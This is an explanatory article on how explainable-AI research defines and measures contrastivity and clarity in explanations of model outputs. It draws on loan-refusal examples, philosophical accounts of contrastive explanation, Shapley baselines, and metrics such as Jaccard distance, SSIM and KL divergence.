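# Contrastivity and Clarity in Explanations of AI Models

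## Explanations of model outputs and the two properties

Researchers in explainable AI try to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Most of their work is on methods that produce explanations. A smaller part is on how to tell a good explanation from a poor one, and two of the qualities they look for are contrastivity and clarity. Roughly, an explanation is contrastive if it fits the case being explained better than it fits other cases, and clear if readers can interpret it in only one way.

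Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and the model turns down an applicant who earns $42,000 a year and moved house eight months ago. The bank could send any of three letters. The first gives the reason as "your credit profile". The second states that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $10,000 more a year. The third gives the reason as "length of residence".

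The credit-profile letter is generic, since the bank could send it to everyone it refuses and, with a word or two changed, to everyone it accepts. The income letter is specific, since it names an entry in the file, a direction and an amount, and most other applicants would need a different amount. The residence letter also names a particular entry, but it is ambiguous. Eight months may be too short at one address, or the bank may mean time spent in the country. An applicant who has just moved will probably assume that the bank means time at one address and that theirs is too short, but one who has lived in the same house for thirty years might reasonably wonder whether that is too long.

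American law forbids lenders to send generic refusal letters but allows ambiguous ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) regulation, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires a lender to give specific, principal reasons for a refusal, and citing its "internal standards or policies" is not enough. However, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". It also accepts "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how a car's age relates to repaying a loan.

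### Models, outputs and targets

The bank's model is a classifier: it sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. Say that the classes are approve, refer to a loan officer, and refuse. For every application the model computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With $z_y$ as the logit of class $y$, the probability of that class is

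$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

so logits of 1, 2 and 3 for approve, refer and refuse become about 9%, 24% and 67%. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the percentages as they are, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. A language model chooses its next word in much the same way, with every word in its vocabulary (strictly, every word fragment) as a class.

To explain an output, one has to specify which class the explanation is about. This class, the target, is usually the predicted class, but it need not be. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on measuring explanation quality, therefore treats what needs explaining as a triple of model, input and label. We write $e(f, x, y)$ for the explanation of model $f$'s score for label $y$ on input $x$. The refused applicant can sensibly ask for $e(f, x, \text{approve})$,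 which would show what in the file raised or lowered the score for approval.

Local explanations cover a single output, while global explanations describe the model as a whole, for instance by ranking income above savings across all applications. In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) note that one can also use a global explanation for an individual prediction, though less accurately. This can easily produce generic reasons, since every applicant receives the same ranking.

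### The forms an explanation takes

An attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the target. If the target is approve, the scores might be −1.1 for income, −0.6 for length of residence and +0.3 for savings. For an image, the parts are pixels or patches, and a heat map of their scores over the picture is called a saliency map. The residence letter is in effect an attribution that names one part of the input and omits its score. Including the −0.6 would still leave the letter ambiguous, because the applicant would learn that their length of residence lowered the model's score for approve, but not whether a longer stay would have raised it.

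A rule set replaces the model with if-then statements, such as "if income is below $50,000 and the applicant has lived at the address for less than a year, refuse". Dembinsky and colleagues class it as a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original, either for all inputs or only for those near the one in question. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that would receive a different output, and the income letter describes one. Written explanations are free text, which a language model can produce with its answer or afterwards. Dembinsky and colleagues leave out text that only inserts attribution scores into a template, because it adds no content to the scores, and they hold that an evaluator should judge the underlying attribution instead.

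### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose now that the model refused the applicant because of a postal code and did not use income. The income letter would still look sensible, but it would be false. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers test explanations, collects several warnings against confusing the two. If a saliency map for a photograph of a dog highlights the grass, the model may have learned to rely on grass, or the method that drew the map may be at fault, and a person cannot tell which by looking at the map.

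Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations raise user satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness, so a study that compares a new method with no explanation gives little evidence that the method is good.

A specific and unambiguous explanation can therefore be wrong, but its errors are easier to catch. Anyone with access to the bank's model can raise the income by $10,000, run the model again and see whether the output changes. To test the residence letter, they would first have to guess whether to raise or lower the number, and the credit-profile letter gives them no specific input to change.

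### The Co-12 list

Nauta and colleagues divide explanation quality into twelve properties rather than treating it as a yes-or-no matter. They call these properties the Co-12 because each name begins with "Co".

| Group | Property | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Faithfulness to the model |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behavior the explanation covers |
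| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | How well the explanation discriminates between this case and other targets or events |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Whether people can understand the features in the explanation and their interactions |
| Presentation | Compactness | Size |
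| Presentation | Composition | Format and organization |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether the explanation includes information about certainty |
| User | Context | Relevance to the user's needs |
| User | Coherence | Agreement with what people already know and believe, i.e. plausibility |
| User | Controllability | Whether the user can correct or interact with the explanation |

Their definition of contrastivity is broad. It starts with how discriminative an explanation is "w.r.t. other events or targets" and connects this with "why not?" and "what if?" questions. It also includes the idea that people explain an event relative to another that did not happen (the foil), and separability, the requirement that different inputs from different populations receive different explanations.

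The tests they found in the literature are narrower, and they sort them into three kinds. Target sensitivity requires that explanations for different targets differ, so that the same evidence isn't given for both refusing and approving a loan. They found that researchers had applied this test only to heat maps. Target discriminativeness requires that the target can be recovered from the explanation alone. To test this, the evaluator trains a separate classifier on the explanations, or clusters them, and checks the result against the true labels. In the data randomization check, the evaluator shuffles the training labels, trains a second model on the shuffled data, and compares its explanations with the original model's. A model that has memorized random labels has learned nothing general about loans, so its explanations should look different.

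None of these tests compares two inputs that receive the same output. A method that sent the same letter to every refused applicant and a different one to every approved applicant would do well on target discriminativeness, even though both letters would be generic.

Researchers also disagree about what the tests show. Dembinsky and colleagues classify data randomization as a test of fidelity, their word for faithfulness, but comparisons between classes as a test of plausibility, because people expect different outputs to have different reasons. That seems only half right. If the model relies on different evidence for "refuse" and "approve", a method that gives the same explanation for both is unfaithful to the model. If the model relies on the same evidence for both, any difference between the explanations comes from the method, so a high score on the comparison isn't evidence that the method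 is good.

Nauta and colleagues also counted how often researchers test their explanations. They reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method and were published at twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing, while 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, or about one paper in twenty, involved experts in the field of application. Papers that measured any of the twelve properties mostly measured one or two, and contrastivity was not among the five most popular. In a slightly wider set of 361 papers, the review lists only 18 under the three contrastivity tests.

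Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) later found a far lower rate of user studies in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI they identified, 128, or 0.7%, had tested explanations with people. The gap between 22% and 0.7% is largely due to method. Nauta and colleagues reviewed the main text of every paper in their set. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts and read only the 253 papers whose wording there suggested human participants, so they would have missed user studies not mentioned there. Their figure is best taken as a lower bound, though they point out that even a tenfold error would bring it only to 7%. Perhaps more tellingly, 109 of the 237 relevant papers whose wording did suggest human evaluation contained none.

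### Several meanings for each word

"Clarity" has no settled definition. Markus and colleagues call an explanation clear if it is unambiguous, meaning that it gives a single rationale that is similar for similar cases. *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations* (Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the explanation be unambiguous. The Co-12 list doesn't treat clarity as a separate property, but mentions it under composition as something that good presentation increases. An explanation can be clear under one of these definitions and unclear under another. Zhou and colleagues remark that a person refused a mortgage may want the main reasons, while a legal dispute may call for a list of every factor. Each item on such a list could be unambiguous even if the list as a whole gives no single rationale.

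"Contrastivity" covers at least three relations. One is between explanations of different outputs for the same input, as when the evaluator compares $e(f, x, \text{refuse})$ with $e(f, x, \text{approve})$. Another is between explanations of different inputs, where the concern is the generic letter. Dembinsky and colleagues call these two output contrastivity and input contrastivity, and found only five publications that propose a measure of the first and two that propose a measure of the second.

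An explanation method can have one property without the other. If the bank answered every question about a refusal with "income" and every question about an approval with "savings", its explanations would be completely different for the two outputs but identical for all applicants asking about the same output. If it instead sent each applicant a copy of their whole file, every applicant would get a different explanation, but it would be the same whether they asked about refusal or approval.

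Recent papers sometimes use "contrastivity" in a way that fits neither relation. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), it means that the explanation changes when a change to the input also changes the output. Continuity is the counterpart for input changes that don't change the output. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) evaluates explanations built from prototypes (representative examples) and defines contrastivity as the distance between the prototypes.

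The remaining relation is between what happened and a foil, within a single explanation. The applicant may want to know why the model refused the loan rather than referring it to an officer, and the answer may differ from the reason it refused rather than approved. The foil can also be another person. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (2025) covers conclusions that a program draws by logic from a store of facts, such as why Alice got an interview and Bob did not. In the explanation, what they have in common is that both have published, and the difference is that Alice published in a journal and has funding.

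Lenders already make comparisons of this kind, and the choice of comparison can change the reason they give. The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons for a refusal from a points-based credit score. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose our applicant scored 30 points for income and 10 for length of residence, while people who just passed averaged 36 and 20, and all applicants averaged 50 and 22. The applicant's larger shortfall is in residence under the first method and in income under the second.

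## Contrastive questions: why this outcome rather than that one

A lender's reason for refusing an applicant can depend on which other people it compares the applicant with. Around 1980, several philosophers argued that explanation in general depends on a comparison. On their view, someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why P (the fact) happened rather than Q (the foil).

Alan Garfinkel's example was the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. The journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocery shops. As Miller (2018) recounts in *Contrastive Explanation*, Garfinkel concluded that what we explain is a state of affairs "together with a definite space of alternatives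 to it".

Bas van Fraassen called the fact and its alternatives the contrast class. On his account, anyone who asks a why-question presupposes that the fact is true and the alternatives are false, and the answer has to be true and relevant. When our applicant asks why the model refused the loan, the class might contain only refusal and approval, or it might also contain referral. The account still needs a way to tell which causes are relevant to which contrast.

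### The difference condition

Peter Lipton proposed the difference condition in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). On his account, an answer to "why P rather than Q?" has to name something that helped bring about P and had no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen.

His best-known example is paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause. Suppose that Smith has it and two other men do not. (Lipton uses only Jones and varies his medical history, but it is easier to follow with two people.)

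| | Untreated syphilis | Paresis |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Yes | Yes |
| Jones | No | No |
| Brown | Yes | No |

If Smith and Brown both had syphilis, Jones didn't, and only Smith got paresis, then syphilis explains why Smith got paresis rather than Jones. It doesn't explain why Smith got it rather than Brown, even though it is a cause of Smith's illness, because Brown had syphilis too. We would have to find some other difference between them, for instance that Brown died of something else before the disease could reach his brain. If doctors know of no such difference, they can't explain the contrast with Brown, however much they know about syphilis.

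A complete list of causes would not show which ones explain why one outcome occurred rather than another, even though it would cover every foil. In *Making a Difference*, a later paper, Lipton gives the example of a car belching black smoke. Many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal running, so an owner who had the full list and removed one of them might only stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. In much the same way, a refused applicant with a copy of their whole file still needs to know why they were refused rather than accepted.

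Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that contrastive questions are not a separate kind of question, because "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?". If P and Q can't both happen, we can explain P and then point out that P ruled out Q. Lipton replies that this can't work for Smith and Jones, because both could have had paresis and Smith's illness did not protect Jones. He thinks it also fails when only one of the two outcomes can happen. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he and Williams run especially well but Christie does not. The altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. On Temple's account, the same explanation would answer both questions, because a race has only one winner.

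Like the race, the bank's model has exactly one outcome, the class it predicts. A low income may lower the logit for "approve" without changing the gap between the logits for "refuse" and "refer". The low income would then help explain why the model refused the loan rather than approving it, but not why it refused rather than referred it.

The dispute continues. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes philosophers who think all scientific explanations are contrastive, others who think none are, and a compatibilist view on which the two sides disagree only about words. The dispute makes little difference here. Even if Temple is right, the question is still "why refuse and not refer?", and the bank can't answer it without knowing that the applicant has referral in mind.

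David Lewis accepted contrastive questions but proposed a different test, that the explanation must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. By this test, Monash University's invitation explains why Lewis went there in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Lipton objects that the invitation would pass the test even if Oxford had also invited him, in which case it would not explain his choice. The difference condition avoids this problem because it depends on what actually happened in both places.

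It is odd to say "rather than" if the fact and the foil can both be true. Lipton's answer is that Jones stands in for a healthy Smith. We want to know how Smith's past would have differed had he stayed healthy, but nobody can observe that, so we look at a similar man who stayed healthy. A bank has an advantage over a doctor because it can edit a copy of the applicant's file and rerun the model. It still has to decide what to edit, since the model would approve many different files. Comparing the applicant's file with that of one approved applicant narrows the choice, because everything the two files share stays fixed.

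Lipton leaves some problems open, including which differences to cite when there are several. A refused applicant might have a lower income, a shorter time at their address and larger savings than an approved one. The explanation should leave out savings because they did not contribute to the refusal, but the difference condition doesn't determine whether to cite income, time at the address or both.

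### The argument for contrastive explanations of AI

These ideas reached AI research largely through Miller (2017), who surveyed over 250 publications on explanation in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. The publications came from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and the first of his four main findings is that explanations are contrastive. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, drew on his review to argue that the field should change direction. Most of its methods, they say, produce simplified copies of a model, which help experts who know where the copy breaks down but can mislead everyone else. Put together, the argument has four premises:

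1. When people ask why something happened, they have a foil in mind.
2. The foil determines which causes answer the question.
3. An answer limited to those causes is easier to give and to understand than a full account.
4. People want the same kind of explanation from AI systems as from each other.

If all four are true, explanations of AI outputs should usually be contrastive, at least when they are for the general public.

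According to *Explainable AI* (2017), most scholars who study the subject think that all why-questions have a foil, but Mittelstadt and colleagues mention that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts it. The argument requires only that people usually have a foil when they ask about a particular decision. There is good reason to expect this, because people tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them, and to be surprised they must have expected something else. The premise is less likely to hold for someone who expected the refusal and is just curious about how the bank decides.

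The claim that the foil picks out the relevant causes seems the most secure of the four, as the paresis case shows. It also connects contrast with the problem of generic reasons. Miller imagines a classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a crow. The beak, feathers, wings and feet are good evidence for a crow, but a magpie has them too, so an explanation that lists them would fit either bird. An answer to "why a crow rather than a magpie?" has to mention something like the magpie's white coloring.

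Whether the answer is also simpler depends on the foil. Miller points out that people tend to ask about foils close to the fact, so that the difference is small. They are more likely to ask "why a crow rather than a magpie?" than "why a crow rather than an emu?". Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, drew saliency maps for a photograph that a model had labeled as a bull mastiff. For most of the 999 possible foils, including distant ones such as golf ball and minibus, the map highlighted the dog's face, much as an ordinary map for bull mastiff did. When the foil was a boxer, a similar breed, the map highlighted the snout. A contrastive explanation with a poorly chosen foil can therefore be as generic as any other.

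The last premise is the least certain. Miller supports it with an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people assign human traits to artificial agents and so will expect human kinds of explanation from them. But his review deals with everyday explanations of particular events, and an engineer looking for faults may want something else, such as an overview of how the model behaves across thousands of cases. Even when people get the kind of explanation they ask for, they may not understand the model better, and experiments on readers would need to test whether they do.

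### Miller's definition

Miller also defined the difference condition formally, using structural models. In these models, equations determine each variable's value from the values of others, so one can change a variable and work out what follows. He took the definition of a cause from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, $X = x$ is an actual cause of P if both are true, P would have been false had $X$ taken some other value while certain other variables kept theirs, and $X = x$ includes no unnecessary variables ($X$ may stand for several).

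A contrastive cause is a pair, $\langle X = x,\; X = y \rangle$, with the actual values on the left and the values that would have gone with the foil on the right. It has to meet five conditions:

1. $X = x$ is at least part of an actual cause of P.
2. Q is false.
3. In some hypothetical version of the situation, $X = y$ would be at least part of a cause of Q.
4. The values $x$ and $y$ differ for every variable in $X$.
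5. $X$ is as large as the other conditions allow.

Miller's example is a program that classifies small animals by their features. In his simplified table, a bee has six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, a stinger and four wings. A fly is the same except that it has no stinger and only two wings. All five features cause the output "bee". If someone asks why the program chose bee rather than fly, condition 4 removes the legs and both facts about the eyes, which leaves the stinger and the wings.

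Miller proves that if we change all the contrastive causes to their foil values, the foil comes true. In the example, an animal with no stinger and two wings would be a fly. He also says that "it has four wings instead of two" would be a good answer on its own. But if we change only the wings, we get a two-winged animal with a stinger, which matches nothing in the table, so the program outputs "unknown". The short answer is enough to tell a bee from a fly, but it leaves out a change needed to turn the bee into a fly. Similarly, a refused applicant who learns of only one of two necessary changes could make it and be refused again.

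Miller gets from causes to explanations by taking account of what the asker already knows. Suppose the program outputs "unknown" for a spider that has lost a leg, and the asker knows that the spider has eight eyes and no stinger. The explanation of why the program output "unknown" rather than "spider" is then the pair (seven legs, eight legs).

He gives a separate definition for questions of the form "why P here but Q there?", in which both P and Q happened. One might ask why the program labeled one picture a bee and another a fly, or why its answer for the same picture changed after an update. These questions are easier to handle because the explainer can look up the values for Q instead of imagining them.

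McAreavey and Liu (2023) show in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* that Miller's definition inherits faults from Halpern and Pearl's original account of explanation, which gives strange results when an event has more than one sufficient cause. Imagine a forest fire that could start either from lightning or from a dropped match together with spilled benzine. The asker knows only that lightning struck and that nobody dropped a match unless there was benzine. On the original account, "lightning" does not explain the fire, because the match and the benzine might have started it anyway, but "lightning and no benzine" and "lightning and benzine" both do. McAreavey and Liu rebuild Miller's definition on two newer accounts of explanation, and under both, lightning alone explains the fire. The same problem could easily arise with a model that refuses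 loans to anyone with either a low income or a recent default, since either is sufficient for refusal.

### When nobody states the foil

Miller's definition takes the foil as given, but people often leave it out. An applicant who asks the bank "why did you refuse me?" may want to know why it didn't approve the loan, why it didn't refer the application to an officer, or why it refused them but gave a loan to a neighbor who earns less. The philosopher Khalifa observes that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry takes a very different answer from explaining why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology. If the bank guesses the wrong foil, it will make Sutton's mistake of correctly answering a different question from the one asked.

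The obvious remedy is to ask the applicant. Where that isn't possible, the explainer can try to cover every foil the person might have. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes how to do this for robots that plan their actions, where the foil may be any plan that fits the person's own picture of how the robot works. The explanation must then address all of those plans, so it loses some of the brevity that made contrastive answers attractive.

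An explainer may also choose a foil that suits its own interests. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that malicious explainers could choose explanations that discourage people from contesting a decision. Suppose the bank's model marks down certain postal codes. If the bank compares the refused applicant with an approved one from the same postal code, the difference condition excludes the postal code from the answer because both applicants share it. The bank's letter could then hide the effect of the postal code without saying anything false. An applicant who can name their own foil has some protection against this.

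Even a stated foil may have little effect on the answer. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) examined why a speech translation model had chosen, for instance, the feminine form of a word rather than the masculine. For translation into French, heat maps made with a widely used contrastive score had a correlation of 0.93 with maps made without a foil.

### Baselines as unstated foils

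Many attribution methods have a built-in foil, although their users may not think of it as one. These methods score a feature by comparing the model's output with what it would be without the feature, but for most features "without" has no clear meaning. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of salary in a loan decision. The model can't process an application with no salary, so the method has to substitute a different salary, and it is unclear which one. The input that supplies the substitutes is called the baseline, or reference.

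Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, examined this for Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. The method starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. It does this for every possible order and takes the average. Their example is a model that advises a moving company on whom to hire. It outputs 1 (hire) for men who are good lifters and 0 for everyone else. For a man who is a good lifter, and a baseline $r$, the score for being male is

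$$\phi_{\text{male}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1, r_{\text{lift}}) - f(r_{\text{male}}, r_{\text{lift}})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1, 1) - f(r_{\text{male}}, 1)\big]$$

where the first number in each bracket is 1 for a man, the second is 1 for a good lifter, and $f$ is the model's output. The score for lifting has the same form. Two different baselines give these results:

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Score for being male | Score for lifting |
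|---|---|---|---|
| A woman who is not a good lifter | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A man who is not a good lifter | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the person in the comparison differs between the two rows. The model, the applicant, the target and the output for the baseline are the same. Like Brown in the paresis example, the man who can't lift shares one of the causes, so that cause gets no credit.

Users often average over many baselines. KernelSHAP, a popular method, draws them from the data. In the example, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The average scores are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. An auditor who saw these numbers might conclude that sex hardly matters to the model, even though it would never recommend a woman. The score for being male is low because few of the applicants in the comparison are women.

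The two averages add up to 0.5, the gap between this applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 0.5. They therefore explain why the output is 1 rather than 0.5, although the model never outputs 0.5 for anyone. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes the general point that the average output is the implicit foil of such scores, and that there may be no possible case with that output.

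An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. When Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour, the time of day received an average score of only 3, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet the time of day had the largest score of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. Its score was strongly positive against some baselines and strongly negative against others.

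They recommend that whoever wants the explanation should choose the baselines deliberately, as part of the question. For example, to explain why a student got a B+, one would compare the work with papers that got an A−, not with the whole class. They tried this on Lending Club loan data, using a model that predicts default and a cutoff that accepts 15% of applications. The model had rejected a borrower with a high income. When the baseline was all applicants, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution score of 0.00. When it was accepted applicants only, they had scores of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the main reason both times, at 0.10 and 0.11, so the choice of baseline mattered more for the secondary reasons than for the main one.

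Images raise the same difficulty, since one can't remove a pixel, only change its color. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that if the baseline is a plain grey image, grey pixels will seem to have no effect. If the baseline is a blurred copy of the image, which keeps the colors but loses the fine texture, the model will seem not to use color.

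## Sensitivity to the output: measuring whether explanations for two classes differ

The choice of foil matters only if the explanation method responds to it. Evaluators can check this by comparing explanations of two classes for the same input, as in the target sensitivity test from the review by Nauta and colleagues.

The evaluator has to choose two classes to compare, which is trivial when a model has only two but not when it has a thousand. The evaluator also has to choose a formula for how much the two explanations differ. Both choices can change which methods look good.

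### Counting the nodes that only one map marks

One of the simplest formulas comes from Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their models classify graphs, which consist of nodes and the links between them. In a molecule, for instance, the nodes are atoms and the links are chemical bonds. An attribution gives every node a score. Pope and colleagues draw one such map for each of the model's two classes and then reduce each map to a list of marked and unmarked nodes. Writing $\hat m_0$ and $\hat m_1$ for the reduced maps, they define

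$$\text{contrastivity} = \frac{d_H(\hat m_0, \hat m_1)}{|\hat m_0 \vee \hat m_1|}$$

The numerator is the Hamming distance, the number of nodes that exactly one map marks. The denominator is the number of nodes that at least one map marks. Take a graph with five nodes:

| Node | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for class 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Map for class 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

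Only one map marks each of A, B and D, and together the maps mark A, B, C and D, so the contrastivity is 3/4. The Jaccard distance, a standard measure of how much two sets differ, is one minus the ratio of the size of their overlap to the size of their union. Here the overlap is C alone, so the distance is also 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. The two formulas always give the same value because the nodes that exactly one map marks are the union without the overlap.

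Node E doesn't affect the result. If the formula divided by all five nodes, the score would be 0.6, and adding twenty more unmarked nodes would lower it to 0.12 even though the explanations had not changed. In their *Supplementary*, Pope and colleagues work through a real molecule with 29 atoms. The two maps together mark 14 atoms and have none in common, so the contrastivity is 14/14, or 1.

They tested five methods on five datasets. Two contain scene graphs, whose nodes are the objects in a photograph, and the model has to tell country from urban scenes or indoor from outdoor ones. The other three contain molecules. The model has to predict whether a molecule passes from the blood into the brain (BBBP), blocks a certain enzyme (BACE), or activates the estrogen receptor (TOX21). The average contrastivity, in percent, was as follows:

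| Method | Country/urban | Indoor/outdoor | BBBP | BACE | TOX21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 99.99 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 81.46 | 73.41 | 96.97 | 97.04 | 97.23 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 29.68 | 68.35 | 50.87 | 60.29 | 49.06 |
| Grad-CAM averaged over layers | 58.41 | 59.93 | 41.06 | 29.22 | 44.03 |
| Contrastive gradient | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.20 |

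Pope and colleagues conclude that the contrastive gradient is unsuitable for explaining one class as opposed to another. But arithmetic probably explains much of the results in both the top and bottom rows.

The contrastive gradient measures how fast a class's logit rises as each feature of a node increases. For each node, the method drops the negative values and takes the length of the vector that remains. This can hide differences between classes. For example, a node with two features might have gradients of (2, −1) for class 0 and (−2, 1) for class 1, which are exact opposites. Dropping the negative values leaves (2, 0) and (0, 1), with lengths 2 and 1. Both lengths are above zero, so with a low enough cutoff both maps mark the node, and it counts as agreement. The paper's other figures are consistent with this explanation, since the two gradient maps together left less than 0.3% of atoms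 unmarked on the three molecule datasets.

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature that the network has computed for a node by a weight for the class, adds up the results, and only then drops negative totals. In a two-class model with softmax, every training step changes the two classes' final weights by equal and opposite amounts, so the weights tend to end up close to opposite. A node with a total of +1 for one class then has about −1 for the other, so it appears in only one class's map. The two maps can therefore hardly overlap, whatever the model has learned. With a thousand classes, training doesn't make the weights of any two classes opposite in this way, so one shouldn't expect Grad-CAM to score near 100.

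The score also depends on the cutoff for marking a node, which Pope and colleagues don't state for this metric. If two nodes score 0.30 and 0.05 for one class and 0.05 and 0.30 for the other, a cutoff of 0.01 makes the maps identical and a cutoff of 0.1 makes them completely different.

### Structural similarity and the random class

One can avoid the cutoff by comparing the scores themselves. For saliency maps, a common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers designed to compare two versions of a picture. It compares small windows of the two maps and averages the results. For windows $a$ and $b$,

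$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average score in a window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Suppose that a window has four pixels and the map for the predicted class has the scores (1, 1, 0, 0). Leaving out the constants, we get:

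| Same window in the other class's map | SSIM |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.64 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1 |

A low SSIM is therefore good for contrastivity. Unlike the Jaccard distance, it registers a difference in strength, as in the second row.

SSIM has a drawback for maps that are mostly blank. If both maps are blank in some window, only the constants in its formula remain and the SSIM is exactly 1. Suppose each map highlights 5% of the image and the two highlighted areas don't touch. About 90% of the windows are blank in both maps and score 1, while the rest score about 0, so the average is about 0.9. The same two maps would have a perfect contrastivity of 1 by Pope and colleagues' formula.

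Sixt and colleagues used SSIM in what is often called the random-logit test, and also proved that some attribution methods converge to maps that don't depend on the class. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the test as comparing the map for the top predicted class with the map for a class chosen at random. Other researchers compare the most likely class with the least likely one. In a model with a thousand classes, a random class will usually have nothing to do with the picture. Producing the same map for "bull mastiff" and "minibus" is therefore quite strong evidence against a method. But a method that passes may still fail to distinguish a bull mastiff from a boxer, which is the sort of distinction people ask about.

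It is also unclear what the map for "minibus" should look like when the image contains no minibus. Nauta and colleagues report a stricter test by Wagner and colleagues, who hold that the map should be empty if the image contains no evidence for the class. For each image, Wagner and colleagues generated a map for the least likely class and counted how many of these maps were not empty.

Another variant uses an adversarial attack, a tiny change to the image that makes the model predict a different class. The evaluator then compares the maps for the two predictions. The advantage is that the model actually predicts both classes, but the two inputs differ slightly.

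### Divergence between attribution scores

For text, Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, measure contrastivity with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They treat the scores of the words in a text as shares that add up to 1, with $P(i)$ as the share of word $i$ in the explanation for one class and $Q(i)$ as its share for the other:

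$$KL(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{i} P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The result is 0 if the explanations are identical, and it has no upper limit. Suppose a film review contains just two words that matter, "dull" and "beautiful". The explanation for "positive" gives each a share of 0.5, while the explanation for "negative" gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the positive to the negative explanation is

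$$0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

In the other direction, the KL divergence is about 0.37. The difference between two explanations shouldn't depend on which one comes first, so anyone who reports a KL score has to say which direction they used or average the two.

If the negative explanation gives "beautiful" no share, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite, though in the other direction it is only 0.69. The usual remedy is to replace the zero with a tiny number, but then the score depends on the number chosen. Using 0.001 gives about 2.8, while 0.000001 gives about 6.2. Dembinsky and colleagues list the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the measures for comparing attributions. It compares each explanation with the average of the two, so it stays finite and gives the same result in both directions, which here is 0.22.

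Negative scores are a worse problem, because a share can't be negative. In a two-class model, for example, "beautiful" might score +0.6 for positive and −0.6 for negative, while "dull" scores −0.4 and +0.4. If the evaluator ignores the signs, both explanations have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the divergence is 0. If the evaluator drops the negative scores, only "beautiful" remains in the explanation for positive and only "dull" in the one for negative, so the divergence is infinite. Mersha and colleagues don't say how they turned zero or negative scores into shares, so their numbers are hard to interpret in absolute terms.

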